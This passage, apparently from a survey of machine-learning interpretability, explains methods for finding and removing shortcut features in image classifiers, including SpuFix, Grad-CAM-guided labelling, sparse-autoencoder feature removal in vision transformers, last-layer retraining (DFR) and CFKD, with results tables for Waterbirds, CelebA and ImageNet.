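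new score = old score − Σ max(α(l), 0), with the sum running over the marked components.

For the class "hummingbird", one component responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images. Suppose a photograph of bees on a feeder scores 4 for "hummingbird" and 2.5 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 3 of the 4 points. SpuFix removes those 3 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 1, so the classifier predicts "bee". The feeder can still count towards any other class.

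Grad-CAM helps to choose the components. For each one, a person looks at five training images with a large α(l) and at an artificial image generated to maximise α(l). Grad-CAM maps of these images, computed from α(l) instead of the class score, show where the component responds. The person marks the component as spurious if the images consistently show an object that isn't part of the class and the highlighted areas are mostly outside the class object. Going through all of ImageNet took about 13 hours, and 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained after a second person checked the results. Neuhaus and colleagues did not measure how many of these features a person would have found without the maps.

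To confirm that the features affected predictions, they collected real photographs that showed the feature but not the class, such as feeders without hummingbirds. Four ImageNet networks still classified the feeder photographs as "hummingbird", which the Grad-CAM maps alone could not have shown.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to remove a single feature from a transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few active features from a large set. People can often name such a feature by looking at the images and patches that activate it most. For a picture of a freight car, the researchers traced which features contributed most to the class score, found one for graffiti, and switched it off.

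They did this using one image for each of seven ImageNet classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified as having spurious features. The AUC in the table measures how well the class score separates images that contain the class from images that contain only the spurious feature.

| Vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
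| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's gain, even though SpuFix analyses all the training images of a class. The removal didn't use heat maps over the image. But the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the method would find an unknown one.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) suggests that many networks already have the features they need but give them the wrong weights. The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds were on the matching background. The trained network was 73.8% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers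 replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds themselves.

Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps every layer except the last, which it replaces with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. A group is a combination of class and shortcut. In the invented wolf network, DFR would keep the snow and animal channels unchanged and learn new weights for them from equal numbers of wolves with snow, wolves without snow, huskies with snow and huskies without snow.

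The table gives results for Waterbirds and for recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up 1% of the images. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

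The average falls because most images still follow the shortcut. DFR needs no heat map, and it can weaken a shortcut that has no specific location in the image, such as texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies without their original texture, the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture rose from 21.4% to 30.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.5%.

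Someone still has to know what the shortcut is and label the images by group. A heat map could suggest the shortcut, and SpRAy's clusters could supply rough labels. The size of the smallest group also limits the size of a balanced training set. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a balanced set would contain only 224.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the network remains susceptible to shortcuts. This may be because a new last layer can change the weight of a feature but can't split one that responds to both the disease and the artefact.

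### Repairs with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared several of these repairs on small datasets in which nearly all the images followed the shortcut. They tested P-ClArC, DFR and RR-ClArC, a version of ClArC that fine-tunes the network while penalising the class scores' sensitivity to v. They also tested Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For the methods that need group labels, they ran one version with the correct labels and another with labels from SpRAy.

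The methods based on explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD doesn't use heat maps, so its result isn't evidence for them. It alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed. If only a watermark has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also presents CFKD as a way to find and correct shortcuts without attribution maps.

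Bender helped develop CFKD, so the comparison isn't fully independent. CFKD also depends on a reliable teacher. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in large experiments researchers can use an unbiased model instead, so that nobody has to judge every altered image.

SpRAy limited the methods that needed group labels. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also had too few images that broke the correlation, which made it hard to choose a method's settings. For example, if only five validation images show a malignant lesion with a plaster, one image changes the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.
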